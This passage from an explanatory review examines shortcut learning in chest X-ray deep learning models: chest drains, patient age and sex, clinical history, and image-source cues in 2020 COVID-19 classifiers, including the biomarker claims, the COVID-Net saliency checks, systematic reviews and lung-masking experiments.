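The two gaps measure different things, so they do not show that newer models have mostly stopped using drains. The 2019 study divided only the positive images by drain. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the negatives, so within each of their groups either every image is supposed to have a drain or none is. Drains therefore cannot help a model tell positive from negative images within a group, and a model that looked only at drains would score 0.5 in both groups, with no gap.

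The drain labels are also unreliable. People had annotated drains only in the NIH images with pneumothorax, so *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) trained a network on those annotations and used it to label the images without pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found small drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the totals also look odd. The network found drains in 10,494 of 22,931 negative test images (46%), compared with 11% of negatives in the collection that Li and colleagues used. Differences between the patients probably don't explain a gap that large. Errors in either direction put images in the wrong group and obscure any real difference between the groups.

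*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) has the same problem with labels. It trained a drain detector for the Stanford images and kept only the most confident predictions. The detector reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images.

Pedersen and colleagues also attached prediction layers at 16 points inside the network and measured confidence as each prediction's distance from 0.5. Predictions were more confident for negative images with drains than for those without, but only from the 13th point on. Earlier experiments had found that small, localised cues planted in images also took effect late in a network, so the late difference fits a drain shortcut. However, the measure ignores direction, so predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 count as equally confident. The researchers also urge caution because of the labels.

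### Reading sex, age and body size from the image

Some cues that hold across hospitals are spread through the patient's whole body, unlike a drain, which is a visible object that a radiologist can point to.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied 1,296 patients who developed acute respiratory failure with low blood oxygen at one large hospital in 2017 and 2018. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease are common causes, and their treatments differ. At least two clinicians reviewed each patient's chart and images and rated how likely each diagnosis was. These labels are considerably better than those software extracts from reports.

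The team first trained DenseNet-121 networks to predict patient characteristics. In the hospital's own patients, the AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for a body mass index of at least 30, and 0.97 for having a pacemaker. Age was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.72 for being at least 63. With the much larger public collections, the AUC for age was 0.95 on CheXpert and 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR (where the cutoff was 60), and sex was almost perfectly predictable. Saliency maps suggested that the networks used breast tissue and the shoulder blades to predict sex, and bones and joints to predict age.

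A network could predict from a MIMIC-CXR image whether the patient had Medicaid insurance, with an AUC of 0.70. But a rule based only on the patient's age had the same AUC, so the network may just have been estimating age.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether a diagnostic model would exploit patient attributes such as age by building training sets in which one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. In the set skewed by age, all patients with heart failure were in the older group and all others were in the younger group. The test set had 111 patients, chosen so that heart failure was unrelated to any of the attributes.

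If age perfectly separated patients with heart failure from those without it in the training data, a network that learned age instead of heart failure would make no errors on that data, just as position was enough to classify the stars and moons.

Skewing by sex lowered the AUC for heart failure from 0.81 to 0.66. The public collections have no heart failure label, so the team used pneumonia instead. Its AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. Skewing by age also lowered scores significantly in both public collections. In the hospital's own patients, the drop for age was not significant (P = 0.20), perhaps because the network predicted age less accurately there or because 111 patients were too few to detect a drop.

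### Freezing features learned on pneumonia

The remedy in the same paper reuses a network trained for another disease. Jabbour and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on the two public collections and then on pneumonia in the hospital's patients, assuming that pneumonia was free of the skew. They then froze all but the last layer, which has 1,024 inputs, and trained it to predict heart failure from the skewed data. The table compares this procedure with three simpler ones. Each column shows the AUC for heart failure after training on data skewed by the attribute in its heading.

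| Training | Age | Sex | Body mass index | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, starting from everyday photographs | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All layers, starting from public radiographs | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Last layer only, features from public radiographs | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last layer only, features then trained on pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

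The paper's main comparison for age is between AUCs of 0.66 and 0.84. The confidence intervals are wide (0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92), but the difference was significant when the team compared the two models on the same resampled patients. Not all of the difference comes from pneumonia, because the first model was trained on no other chest radiographs, while the last also used two large collections of them. Pretraining on those collections and freezing the features had already raised the AUC to 0.78.

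When a network learns pneumonia from data in which pneumonia is unrelated to age, features that respond to fluid in the lungs reduce the loss much more than features that respond to age. Freezing the learned features should help because training on the heart failure data can then change only how much weight each one gets. Heart failure also causes fluid in the lungs, so some of these features are useful for detecting it. Clinicians likewise look for the same few signs when they consider different diagnoses.

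This reasoning requires a first task without the skew and two diseases that share visible signs, which Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge is not true of every pair. It also requires that the last layer be unable to recover the attribute from the frozen features. This is hard to ensure, given that Glocker and colleagues could recover patient information even from a network with random weights. When the attribute was sex, the model's heart failure score still separated women from men after the remedy with an AUC of 0.84, down from 0.92 under standard training. That was higher than its AUC of 0.73 for separating patients with heart failure from those without it.

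A second experiment varied how easy the cue was to see. The team blurred every image slightly, using one strength for patients with heart failure and another for the rest, so the patients in the training set stayed the same throughout. Without any skew, the AUC for heart failure was 0.82. When the two strengths were hard to tell apart, the AUC was also 0.82 with the remedy, compared with 0.62 with standard training. When they were easy to tell apart, it fell to 0.69 with the remedy and 0.53 with standard training. The remedy lost most of its advantage when pneumonia was strongly correlated with the blur in the first task.

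In real data, the link between a cue and the diagnosis is seldom perfect, and a few exceptions are enough for a simpler approach, which is to repeat them during training until the groups are balanced. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks on CheXpert to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. They arranged the data so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. Standard training gave an AUC of 0.79 on the ordinary test set but 0.46 on a test set in which the link was reversed. Balancing the groups raised these figures to 0.88 and 0.84.

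Several more elaborate methods that force the network to separate disease from sex achieved an AUC no higher than this, or only slightly higher. Some removed far more information about sex from the features used for the diagnosis, another sign that a network can encode a cue without relying on it. Balancing requires a record of the attribute being balanced, in this case each patient's sex, while freezing does not require knowing which attribute causes the skew.

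### What the patient's record already predicted

Experiments show that networks can exploit skews planted in their data. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026) examined how much an ordinary model's score depends on what a clinician would already know before the X-ray.

Wang and colleagues used patients in MIMIC-CXR who had been in hospital before. For each radiograph, a language model converted the discharge summaries from earlier admissions into numbers, and a classifier used these to predict the new image's label without seeing the image. The AUC was 0.75 for fluid in the lungs (edema), 0.71 for pneumothorax and 0.59 for pneumonia. In a simpler version that counted words, the most useful words for predicting pneumothorax included "tube", "pigtail" (a type of drain) and "cardiothoracic". The classifier estimates the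 probability of disease without using the image, and they used this estimate to test a DenseNet-121 in three ways.

For edema, the image model's AUC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest prior risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. For pneumonia, the two AUCs were nearly the same (0.71 and 0.69).

Next they matched each positive image to a negative one with almost the same prior probability, so that guessing the patient's history could no longer help. The AUC fell for all 13 labels, including from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion.

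The third test kept all the images but weighted them, so that the record no longer predicted the label. An image with label y and prior probability c received the weight

w = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | C = c)

If 4% of images are positive, a positive patient whose chance of being positive was predicted from their record to be 1% gets a weight of 4, and one with a predicted chance of 16% gets a weight of 0.25. Scores also fell for every label under this weighting, but by less, and only six of the 13 drops were significant.

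Matching keeps nearly all the positives but discards most of the low-risk negatives, so the remaining negatives come from sicker patients. Someone who has had chest surgery may have scars, tubes or leftover fluid that make the image hard to read, even for a reader who uses no shortcuts. Wang and colleagues say they cannot separate this explanation from reliance on irrelevant cues, because they did not trace the scores to anything in the images. The smaller drops under weighting suggest that inferred history accounts for only part of the fall from 0.879 to 0.722. Even so, 0.722 is the more relevant figure for a doctor deciding which of two patients with similar histories has a collapsed lung.

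### Clinicians use context too

One could argue that relying on these cues is not a fault, since doctors also consider age and history, and old people do get more pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues accept that learning a correlation can make a model more accurate if the correlation holds across populations. On this view, a network that estimates age from the bones is using the same kind of information that a physician gets from the date of birth.

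The reply is right that age carries information about risk. But risk and evidence from the image enter a diagnosis separately. In Bayes' rule, when the two are independent sources of information,

odds of disease after the image = odds before the image × strength of the evidence in the image

Age affects a patient's odds of disease before the image is read, while an opacity or an enlarged heart is evidence from the image itself. A model that combines both in one score can mislead a clinician who takes the score as evidence from the image alone. Suppose the average patient has a 10% chance of heart failure, or odds of 1 to 9. One patient's age triples the odds and the signs on the image double them, which gives odds of 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. If the model has already included age and the clinician allows for it again, the odds become 18 to 9 and the chance appears to be 67%, which could lead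 to the wrong treatment.

Wang and colleagues argue that a model's usefulness depends partly on whether it detects visible disease or infers a history the clinician already has. Using the patient's age may well improve the average result if nobody else will consider it, as in a program that only ranks images for reading. Even then, it would be better to enter the age as a number rather than have the model infer it from the image, because developers could see how much weight it gets and change that weight for a hospital with different patients.

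Average performance also doesn't show which patients a model fails. Wang and colleagues used a single threshold that correctly cleared 95% of negatives overall. At that threshold, their image model found 60% of pneumothoraces in the highest-risk quarter of patients but only 27% in the lowest-risk quarter. The model ranked low-risk patients at least as well as high-risk ones (AUC 0.86 against 0.84), but it gave them lower scores across the board, so fewer of them crossed the threshold. These misses matter because doctors aren't looking for a collapsed lung in someone with no history of lung trouble.

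Chest drains are harder to defend as context than age. A drain is stronger evidence of a pneumothorax than age is of heart failure, but the doctors who inserted it already know about the pneumothorax. If a hospital used a classifier that relies on drains to decide which radiographs a radiologist reads first, patients whose treatment has begun would be placed ahead of emergency department patients with an undiagnosed pneumothorax.

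## The COVID-19 classifiers of 2020 and the claim of new biomarkers

In the three-hospital study, the hospital was a useful cue because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another. The first COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of this problem. Their developers took nearly all the COVID-19 images from one group of sources and nearly all the other images from a different group, so a network could get almost every answer right by recognising the source. Several teams saw the high accuracy as a hint that their networks had found new biomarkers of COVID-19.

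### Where the COVID-19 images came from

When the pandemic began, there was no collection of COVID-19 radiographs designed for training a model. Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020) described the first public one that March in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*. It had 123 frontal X-rays gathered from websites and publications. They used images that were already public to avoid breaching patients' confidentiality. By June the collection had grown to hundreds of X-rays, and in a second paper with the same main title, Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020) called it the largest public resource of its kind.

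The second paper proposed using the images to predict which patients would need intensive care and which would survive. These tasks compare COVID-19 patients with one another, so the collection is enough by itself. A classifier that detects COVID-19 also needs images of people without it, and the collection had few of those.

Other researchers collected more images by hand. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) combined 134 images from Cohen's repository with 60 from 43 recent articles and 32 from Radiopaedia. It noted that image size depended on the X-ray machine and the source article.

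An image copied from an article has been through more processing than one taken directly from a hospital archive. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) looked back at the image sources they had used in an earlier study. Many of the images had been taken from PDF files, shrunk, processed by unknown methods and saved in a colour format. These steps can leave traces unrelated to the patient.

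The patients were not typical either. In their systematic review of COVID-19 imaging models, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) point out that unusual or severe cases are more likely to be published. Anyone could upload images to many of the public repositories, and there was no assurance that every case was confirmed.

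The same radiographs also circulated under several names. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) lists two more collections of images from Cohen's repository with new annotations. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and released under a new name. They found one study whose supposedly external test set included the training data.

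### Controls from older collections, including young children

Developers took images of people without COVID-19 from collections that predated the pandemic. One was the NIH collection. *Evaluation of deep learning-based approaches for COVID-19 classification* describes another, from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China, as 5,856 radiographs of children, some healthy and some with pneumonia.

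The children were between one and five years old. Of the 61 studies that Roberts and colleagues reviewed in detail, 16 used these images as controls, and the papers commonly failed to mention the patients' ages. Ben Ahmed and colleagues report that the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, that the difference in rib cage size is plain to see, and that convolutional networks can learn size.

A classifier trained on such data can score well by separating adults from small children. It would then be useless in a hospital for adults, because it would classify a 50-year-old with bacterial pneumonia as a COVID-19 case.

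### When the source gives away the label

If one source supplies only positive images and another only negative ones, every systematic difference between the sources, such as side-marker style, image sharpness, patient age or the year the images were taken, is perfectly correlated with the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this near worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

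The formula used earlier for a rule with two scores shows how extreme this is. A rule that gives the high score to every image from the COVID-19 source catches every positive and flags no negative, so

AUC = (1 + TPR − FPR)/2 = (1 + 1 − 0)/2 = 1.0

In the three-hospital study, the corresponding rule, which used only the hospital, had an AUC of 0.861. The hospital did not fully determine the label, so a network could still improve its predictions by using information from the lungs. When the source determines every label, a network that already predicts from the source cannot lower its training loss further by using the lungs. It might still learn signs of disease, since they also lower the loss, but nothing in the training favours them over the source.

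Adding more sources does not help if each one still supplies only one label. The usual remedy of balancing the groups does not help either, because when all the images from a source share a label, there are no exceptions to repeat during training. Janizek says in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science that the known techniques for reducing such associations don't work when the association is perfect.

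### A network trained on 3,905 radiographs

Apostolopoulos, Aznaouridis and Tzani (2020) made the most explicit claim about biomarkers, in *Extracting possibly representative COVID-19 Biomarkers from X-Ray images with Deep Learning approach*. They first reasonably criticized earlier classifiers for separating COVID-19 only from other pneumonia and from normal lungs. Those classifiers could not show that COVID-19 leaves a distinct "fingerprint" on a radiograph, because nobody had compared it with lung diseases besides pneumonia.

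They therefore assembled a wider pool of 3,905 images in seven classes. The 455 COVID-19 images came from Cohen's repository and other public sources, including Radiopaedia and the Italian Society of Medical and Interventional Radiology. Another 910 images, showing bacterial or viral pneumonia, came from the collection of young children's radiographs. The NIH collection supplied 1,199 images of four conditions: edema, pleural effusion, fibrosis (scarring of the lung) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, listed as emphysema in the results. The paper gives no source for the remaining 1,341 images, which were normal.

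The team trained MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, in three ways. In the first, they kept all the filters it had learned from everyday photographs and trained only a new classifier on top. In the second, called fine-tuning, they also retrained between one and 11 of the later blocks of layers. In the third, they trained the whole network from scratch on the radiographs.

They tested each version by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the images at random into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. The table shows the main results.

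| Training | Accuracy, COVID-19 or not | Accuracy, seven classes | Sensitivity to COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused features | 88.81% | 51.98% | 4.62% |
| Fine-tuning, 1 block | 86.44% | 50.24% | 11.22% |
| Fine-tuning, 7 blocks | 90.37% | 43.43% | 63.52% |
| Fine-tuning, 11 blocks | 92.33% | 75.67% | 82.96% |
| From scratch | 99.18% | 87.66% | 97.36% |

Sensitivity is the share of COVID-19 images that the model identifies. The network with reused features identified 21 of the 455. Its two-class accuracy was still 88.81% because COVID-19 was rare in the pool. Labeling every image negative for COVID-19 would be right for 3,450 of the 3,905 images, or 88.35%. The network trained from scratch identified 443 of the 455 and wrongly flagged only 20 of the 3,450 others.

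### From high accuracy to biomarkers

Apostolopoulos and colleagues compare the top and bottom rows of the table, where features learned from everyday photographs failed and features learned from the radiographs themselves succeeded. They infer that the successful features must be specific to these radiographs, and that some may be real markers of the disease because they led to accurate diagnoses. At one point they go further and suggest that the features "may be gene or other signatures".

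The paper also cautions that a biomarker needs confirmed significance and that most features in a network may be irrelevant to the outcome. It calls deep learning's ability to extract biomarkers questionable, because nobody can readily see what a network is using. It leaves the idea to future research, although its conclusion says there is "sufficient evidence" to justify that research.

The team also acknowledged that they had no demographic information, that the COVID-19 sample was small and may have come from patients with severe symptoms, and that the pneumonia images were older. They did not discuss the consequences of taking the images for each disease from a different collection.

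Other studies also suggested that deep learning might extract biomarkers. *Evaluation of deep learning-based approaches for COVID-19 classification* describes one such earlier study, which used 1,442 images, 224 of them of COVID-19, and reached an accuracy of 94.72% with MobileNetV2. *Transfer Learning to Detect COVID-19 Automatically from X-Ray Images* reports an accuracy of 98.72% and says that deep learning "might be able to extract significant biological markers".

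That last study used networks pretrained on other images, and MobileNet was among the best. These networks did about as well as the one trained from scratch and led to the same suggestion, which weakens the inference by Apostolopoulos and colleagues that the distinguishing features emerge when a network learns from radiographs alone. Ben Ahmed and colleagues froze the convolutional filters of a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, and it still separated COVID-19 from other pneumonia with an AUC of 0.997 on unseen images from the same sources. So the sensitivity of 4.62% may have had more to do with how Apostolopoulos and colleagues set up that version of MobileNetV2 than with what COVID-19 looks like.

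### Could the network have recognised the source instead?

Even if training from scratch did make the difference, the features the network learned may be specific to how the radiographs were collected. Training from scratch lets a network fit its filters to whatever distinguishes the classes in the training images. That could be an unknown effect of COVID-19 on the lungs, but it could equally be the blur of a shrunken figure, compression artifacts or the proportions of a child's chest.

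Adding more diseases was sensible but did not solve this problem. The images of the four extra conditions all came from the NIH, so the comparison tested the network's ability to tell COVID-19 images from NIH images as much as its ability to tell COVID-19 from edema.

The pattern of errors gives some indication of what the network had learned. The table shows the published results for the network trained from scratch, with the four NIH conditions combined.

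| Actual class | Called COVID-19 | Called one of the NIH conditions | Called pneumonia | Called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (455) | 443 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| NIH conditions (1,199) | 16 | 1,182 | 1 | 0 |
| Pneumonia in children (910) | 3 | 0 | 907 | 0 |
| Normal (1,341) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,340 |

The network put 99.2% of the images in the correct one of these four groups, but within the NIH group it named the right condition for only 733 of 1,199 images (61%). Of its 482 total errors, 449 confused one NIH condition with another. It mixed up edema and pleural effusion 67 times, but edema and COVID-19 only twice, once in each direction, though both can cloud the lungs.

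One would expect this result from a network that relied heavily on the source of the images, which distinguishes COVID-19 from edema but not edema from effusion. The network did learn something besides the source, since always guessing the most common NIH condition would be right only 26% of the time.

But the same pattern could have other causes. Apostolopoulos and colleagues suggest that the diseases the classifier confused are hard to tell apart on a radiograph. One patient can have both edema and an effusion, and some of the NIH labels are wrong. Any classifier would be less accurate within that group of diseases.

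The version with reused features mistook 287 of the normal images for pneumonia, but only 10 of the 1,199 NIH images. The normal images may therefore have come from the same collection of children as the pneumonia images. If so, the network trained from scratch never confused healthy children with sick ones, and a difference in source cannot explain that part of its score.

How the team prepared the images could have added a cue. They reduced every radiograph to 200 × 200 pixels and padded those that weren't square with black. If images from different collections tended to have different shapes, the black borders would have helped identify the collection. The small random shifts and rotations applied during training would not have hidden the borders.

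Some of the accuracy might also come from testing the network on patients whose images were also in the training set, since it can recognise those patients without learning anything general about the disease. The paper describes dividing the images at random and does not mention keeping each patient's images together. Public COVID-19 collections often had several images per patient. DeGrave and colleagues counted 408 radiographs from 262 patients in Cohen's repository, and Roberts and colleagues warn that the same image was likely to appear in more than one source.

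All of these are possible, but nobody has shown that this network used a border, a marker, the patients' ages or any other artifact. The paper includes no saliency maps, no test on images from a new source, and no experiment that altered a cue to see whether the output changed. Other researchers later covered the lungs or tested on unseen sources, but they used other networks, so their results make a source shortcut more likely here but do not establish it.

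The biomarker claim is still weaker than the shortcut explanation. Its main evidence was the classifiers' high accuracy, which they could have achieved by recognising the source of each radiograph, without detecting any new sign of disease.

### COVID-Net's search for critical factors

Apostolopoulos and colleagues did not know what their network was using. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) built one of the best-known COVID-19 classifiers, described in *COVID-Net*, and tried to find out what it was using. They hoped to check that the network used proper evidence and to help clinicians notice new signs of infection.

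The COVIDx dataset combined five public repositories into 13,975 radiographs of 13,870 patients. Only 358 images, from 266 patients, showed COVID-19. All the normal images and most of the images of other pneumonia came from a challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America, which had drawn on the NIH collection. The COVID-19 images came from the other four repositories, including Cohen's.

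The separation was not quite complete, because Cohen's repository also supplied some of the other pneumonia cases. The figures in *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* imply that the repository held 44 images of diseases other than COVID-19 at one stage of its growth. If COVIDx included all 44, a rule that labelled every image from the COVID-19 repositories positive would wrongly flag 44 of 13,617 negatives (0.3%) and have an AUC of 0.998.

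COVID-Net had an accuracy of 93.3% on the test images, compared with 90.6% for a ResNet-50 trained on the same data. It detected 91.0% of the COVID-19 cases, and 98.9% of the images it labelled as COVID-19 were COVID-19 cases. These figures come from an internal test, so they can't show how much the model relied on recognising an image's repository rather than reading the lungs.

Wang, Lin and Wong knew that networks could exploit irrelevant marks. They cropped the top 8% of every image because text often appears there, and they checked the trained network with GSInquire. This method's "inquisitor" component feeds a radiograph into the network, records how the network's parts respond, and converts the responses into a set of parameter changes. It then projects these changes back onto the image to mark the regions that the team calls critical factors.

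In several example images of COVID-19 patients, the marked regions lay mainly inside the lungs. The team concluded that the network did not rely on marks outside the body, embedded symbols or imaging artifacts. They also said that in correctly identified cases, the regions often matched signs that radiologists already use, such as hazy opacities in both lungs.

This is limited evidence, because the paper shows only a few images and gives no count of how often the marked regions matched a known sign. Janizek warns in the Allen School article that a system can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many.

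Dack and Dai found that a region inside the lungs can also carry information about the image's source. A map that highlights the lung shows where the useful pixels were, but the network could have been responding to an opacity or to the texture left by image processing.

The check was reassuring because the marked regions matched what radiologists already knew. A new sign would appear as an unfamiliar region, but an artifact would look the same. To tell them apart, researchers would need evidence from outside the map, such as from tissue samples or patients at other hospitals. *COVID-Net CXR-2* (2021), which describes a later version of the network, repeats the hope that the method will help clinicians find visual indicators of COVID-19.

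Wang, Lin and Wong described COVID-Net as "by no means a production-ready solution" and released it for others to build on. Multiple hospitals deployed it, according to evidence reported by the Allen School, which said it was unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals are wary of liability.

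### The systematic reviews

Roberts and colleagues wanted to find which of the many published models might be useful in a clinic. They searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19, or to predict its course, from chest radiographs or CT scans. The search returned 2,212 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they judged the remaining 319 on the quality of their documentation.

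Of 254 papers on deep learning, the reviewers excluded 215 at this stage because they left out details needed to reproduce the work. The most common problem, found in 132 papers, was an inadequate explanation of how the researchers chose their final model. The reviewers stress that excluding a paper was not a judgment of its model, and they excluded some papers from leading journals.

After screening, 61 studies remained in the preprint of the review and 62 in the final version. The reviewers judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Of the preprint's 61 studies, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the risk for the other seven was unclear. Patient selection was the most common problem, and only six studies had a low risk of bias in that respect. The reasons included unverified public images and controls who differed greatly from the COVID-19 patients,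 such as young children.

Only 13 studies reported an external test, including the one whose test set overlapped with its training data. Another 47 (48 in the final count) had internal validation only, so most of the studies had no means of detecting whether their models relied on shortcuts. The review does not show how many models did, because the reviewers did not run them.

A second review, *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, was slightly less bleak. It covered 463 manuscripts from all of 2020 and rated 12 of them highly for maturity. It also included other kinds of imaging and tasks other than diagnosis, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of the first review.

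Roberts and colleagues recommend a simple check when a network is believed to have isolated features specific to COVID-19. They suggest running it on radiographs from before the pandemic, where every positive result would be false. The images would have to come from collections not used in training, because a network that had learned to recognise its old controls would pass easily.

The reviewers also tried to assess bias in each study's predictors, the measurements from which a model makes its prediction. They could not do this for 38 of the studies, because a deep network had extracted the features and these were too abstract for anyone to say what they measured. A team that wants to present such features as biomarkers would first have to identify what they respond to in the image.

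## COVID-19 images classified with the lungs covered

If a network can detect COVID-19 by recognising where an image came from, it should perform almost as well with the lungs covered. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) tested this by blacking out the middle of each radiograph and training a network on the rest.

### Identifying the collection from the margins

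The COVID-19 images came from Cohen's repository, which then held 144 frontal radiographs. The other images came from the NIH collection, CheXpert and a set of 5,863 children's radiographs released on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. The researchers shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels and placed a black square over the centre. The largest square was 300 pixels wide and covered 69% of the area of a square image.

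They then trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to predict which of the four collections an image came from.

Because 144 images were too few for a separate test set, Maguolo and Nanni divided them into 11 parts and trained the network 11 times, holding out a different part for testing each time. As far as the records allowed, they kept all the images uploaded by one doctor in the same part. Otherwise the network might have done well by recognising features of hospitals in its training data.

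The table shows the AUC for telling each pair of collections apart in three runs.

| Collections | 300-pixel square | 270-pixel square | 240-pixel square, with contrast equalised and images cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and NIH | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| COVID-19 and CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| COVID-19 and children | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| NIH and CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
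| NIH and children | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CheXpert and children | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUC of 0.76 for CheXNet's detection of pneumonia on whole NIH images. They also describe a classifier that reached 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository and 50 healthy images from the children's collection. That accuracy is little evidence that the classifier relied on the lungs, because a network given images with most of the lungs covered separated the same two sources almost perfectly (third row of the table).

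With the largest square, the network assigned only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images (61%) to the right collection. The AUCs were still high because it assigned few NIH images (about 3%) to the COVID-19 collection.

### Equalising the contrast and cropping the images

Two simple cues could have revealed which collection an image came from. The CheXpert images had visibly stronger contrast than the others, and image proportions differed between collections.

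The black square may even have made an image's original proportions easier to detect. The researchers resized every image to 227 × 227 pixels before giving it to AlexNet. In an image 480 pixels wide and 360 high, the largest black square would become a rectangle covering 83% of the height but only 63% of the width.

For the third run, Maguolo and Nanni evened out the contrast with a standard method that adjusts grey levels region by region. They also cropped the top and bottom of each image to make its height 90% to 100% of its width. No AUC fell by more than 0.03 compared with the first run, so the network could distinguish the collections without either cue.

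The share of COVID-19 images assigned to the right collection fell much further, from 61% to 41%. Maguolo and Nanni found this promising, but judging by the AUCs, the network still ranked the images nearly as well as before. A two-way classifier with a different threshold could recover most of the separation. The square was also smaller in this run, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the processing.

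### Leaving one control collection out of training

Testing a network on controls from a source it has never seen is another way to stop it from using the source to classify images. In their second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet to label images as COVID-19 or not, using Cohen's repository and two of the three control collections. They tested it on held-out COVID-19 images and the third control collection. The centres of the images were still black, so the AUC should have been close to 0.5 if the test had removed the source cues.

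The AUC was 0.68 when the unseen controls came from the NIH, 0.62 when they came from CheXpert and 0.36 when they were the children's images. These scores are far below those in the first experiment, which means that much of what the network had learned about the controls applied only to the collections in its training data.

When the researchers grouped the images by patient instead of by doctor, the first two scores stayed the same and the third rose to 0.42. There were only 144 COVID-19 images and no confidence intervals, so small differences between these scores mean little.

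### How a score can fall below chance

An AUC of 0.36 means that, given a random COVID-19 image and a random child's image, the network gave the child's image the higher COVID-19 score 64% of the time. To be wrong that often, it must have learned something that predicts the wrong class in the new images.

Every training image without COVID-19 came from the NIH or CheXpert collections. The network could do well by giving a low score to anything that looked like those two collections and a high score to everything else. The children's images look like neither, so they get high scores. The COVID-19 images came from doctors all over the world, and some resemble NIH or CheXpert images, so those get lower scores.

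Maguolo and Nanni give roughly this explanation. They plotted the features from the network's last hidden layer and found that the COVID-19 images were closer to the other collections than those collections were to one another.

The formula used earlier for a rule with two scores shows how few such images it takes. Suppose every child's image gets the high score, so that FPR = 1, and 72% of the COVID-19 images get it too. Then

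AUC = (1 + TPR − FPR)/2 = (1 + 0.72 − 1)/2 = 0.36

This would only require 28% of the COVID-19 images to resemble the training controls. Those images would get low scores, but the scores could still be above the threshold for a positive result. The network could therefore label nearly every image in this experiment as COVID-19 and still tend to rank the COVID-19 images below the others.

Reversing the scores would raise the AUC from 0.36 to 0.64 without making them more useful for diagnosis. The scores that gave an AUC of 0.68 on the NIH images are no more useful either. Whether the AUC is above or below 0.5 depends largely on whether the new controls look more like the old controls or the COVID-19 images. An external AUC modestly above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model detects the disease, at least when all the new images are negative.

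### Cues that are sufficient but might go unused

The first experiment shows that cues outside the middle of the image are enough for a high score. With the lungs covered, AlexNet had little else to use, so a network trained on whole images might not rely on those cues.

Maguolo and Nanni therefore recommend that any result obtained with Cohen's repository be reported with a baseline model that identifies which collection each image came from. This seems right, because if the baseline reaches 0.99 with the lungs covered, a classifier's score of 0.99 on whole images isn't evidence that it has learned to recognise COVID-19.

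Another objection is that the margins contain some medical information. The square leaves the edges of some lungs visible, and COVID-19 opacities often lie toward the outer and lower parts of the lungs. The bones and the outline of the body carry information about age and build. The images also show traces of treatment, such as the leads of a heart monitor, which *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) estimates are visible in 30% of COVID-19 images.

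These probably account for only a small part of the result. The 270-pixel square exposed more of the lungs than the 300-pixel one, and none of the AUCs rose. The network also separated the NIH images from the CheXpert images with an AUC of 0.999, although neither collection contained any COVID-19 images. The published counts imply that the CheXpert test set had only 33 images, but the network did just as well at separating the NIH images from the children's collection, which together had thousands of test images. The children's age helps to explain that result, but not the one for NIH and CheXpert.

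If anything, covering the centre understates how well a network can recognise the source. Maguolo and Nanni call their figures a minimum, since the square also hid any source cues in the middle of the image. Dack and Dai later showed that this region contains plenty of cues, as their network identified the collection from the heart and lungs alone. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found that contrast and sharpness can themselves be shortcuts in COVID-19 classification. Both depend on the equipment and its settings and affect the whole image, so masking cannot separate them from the lungs.

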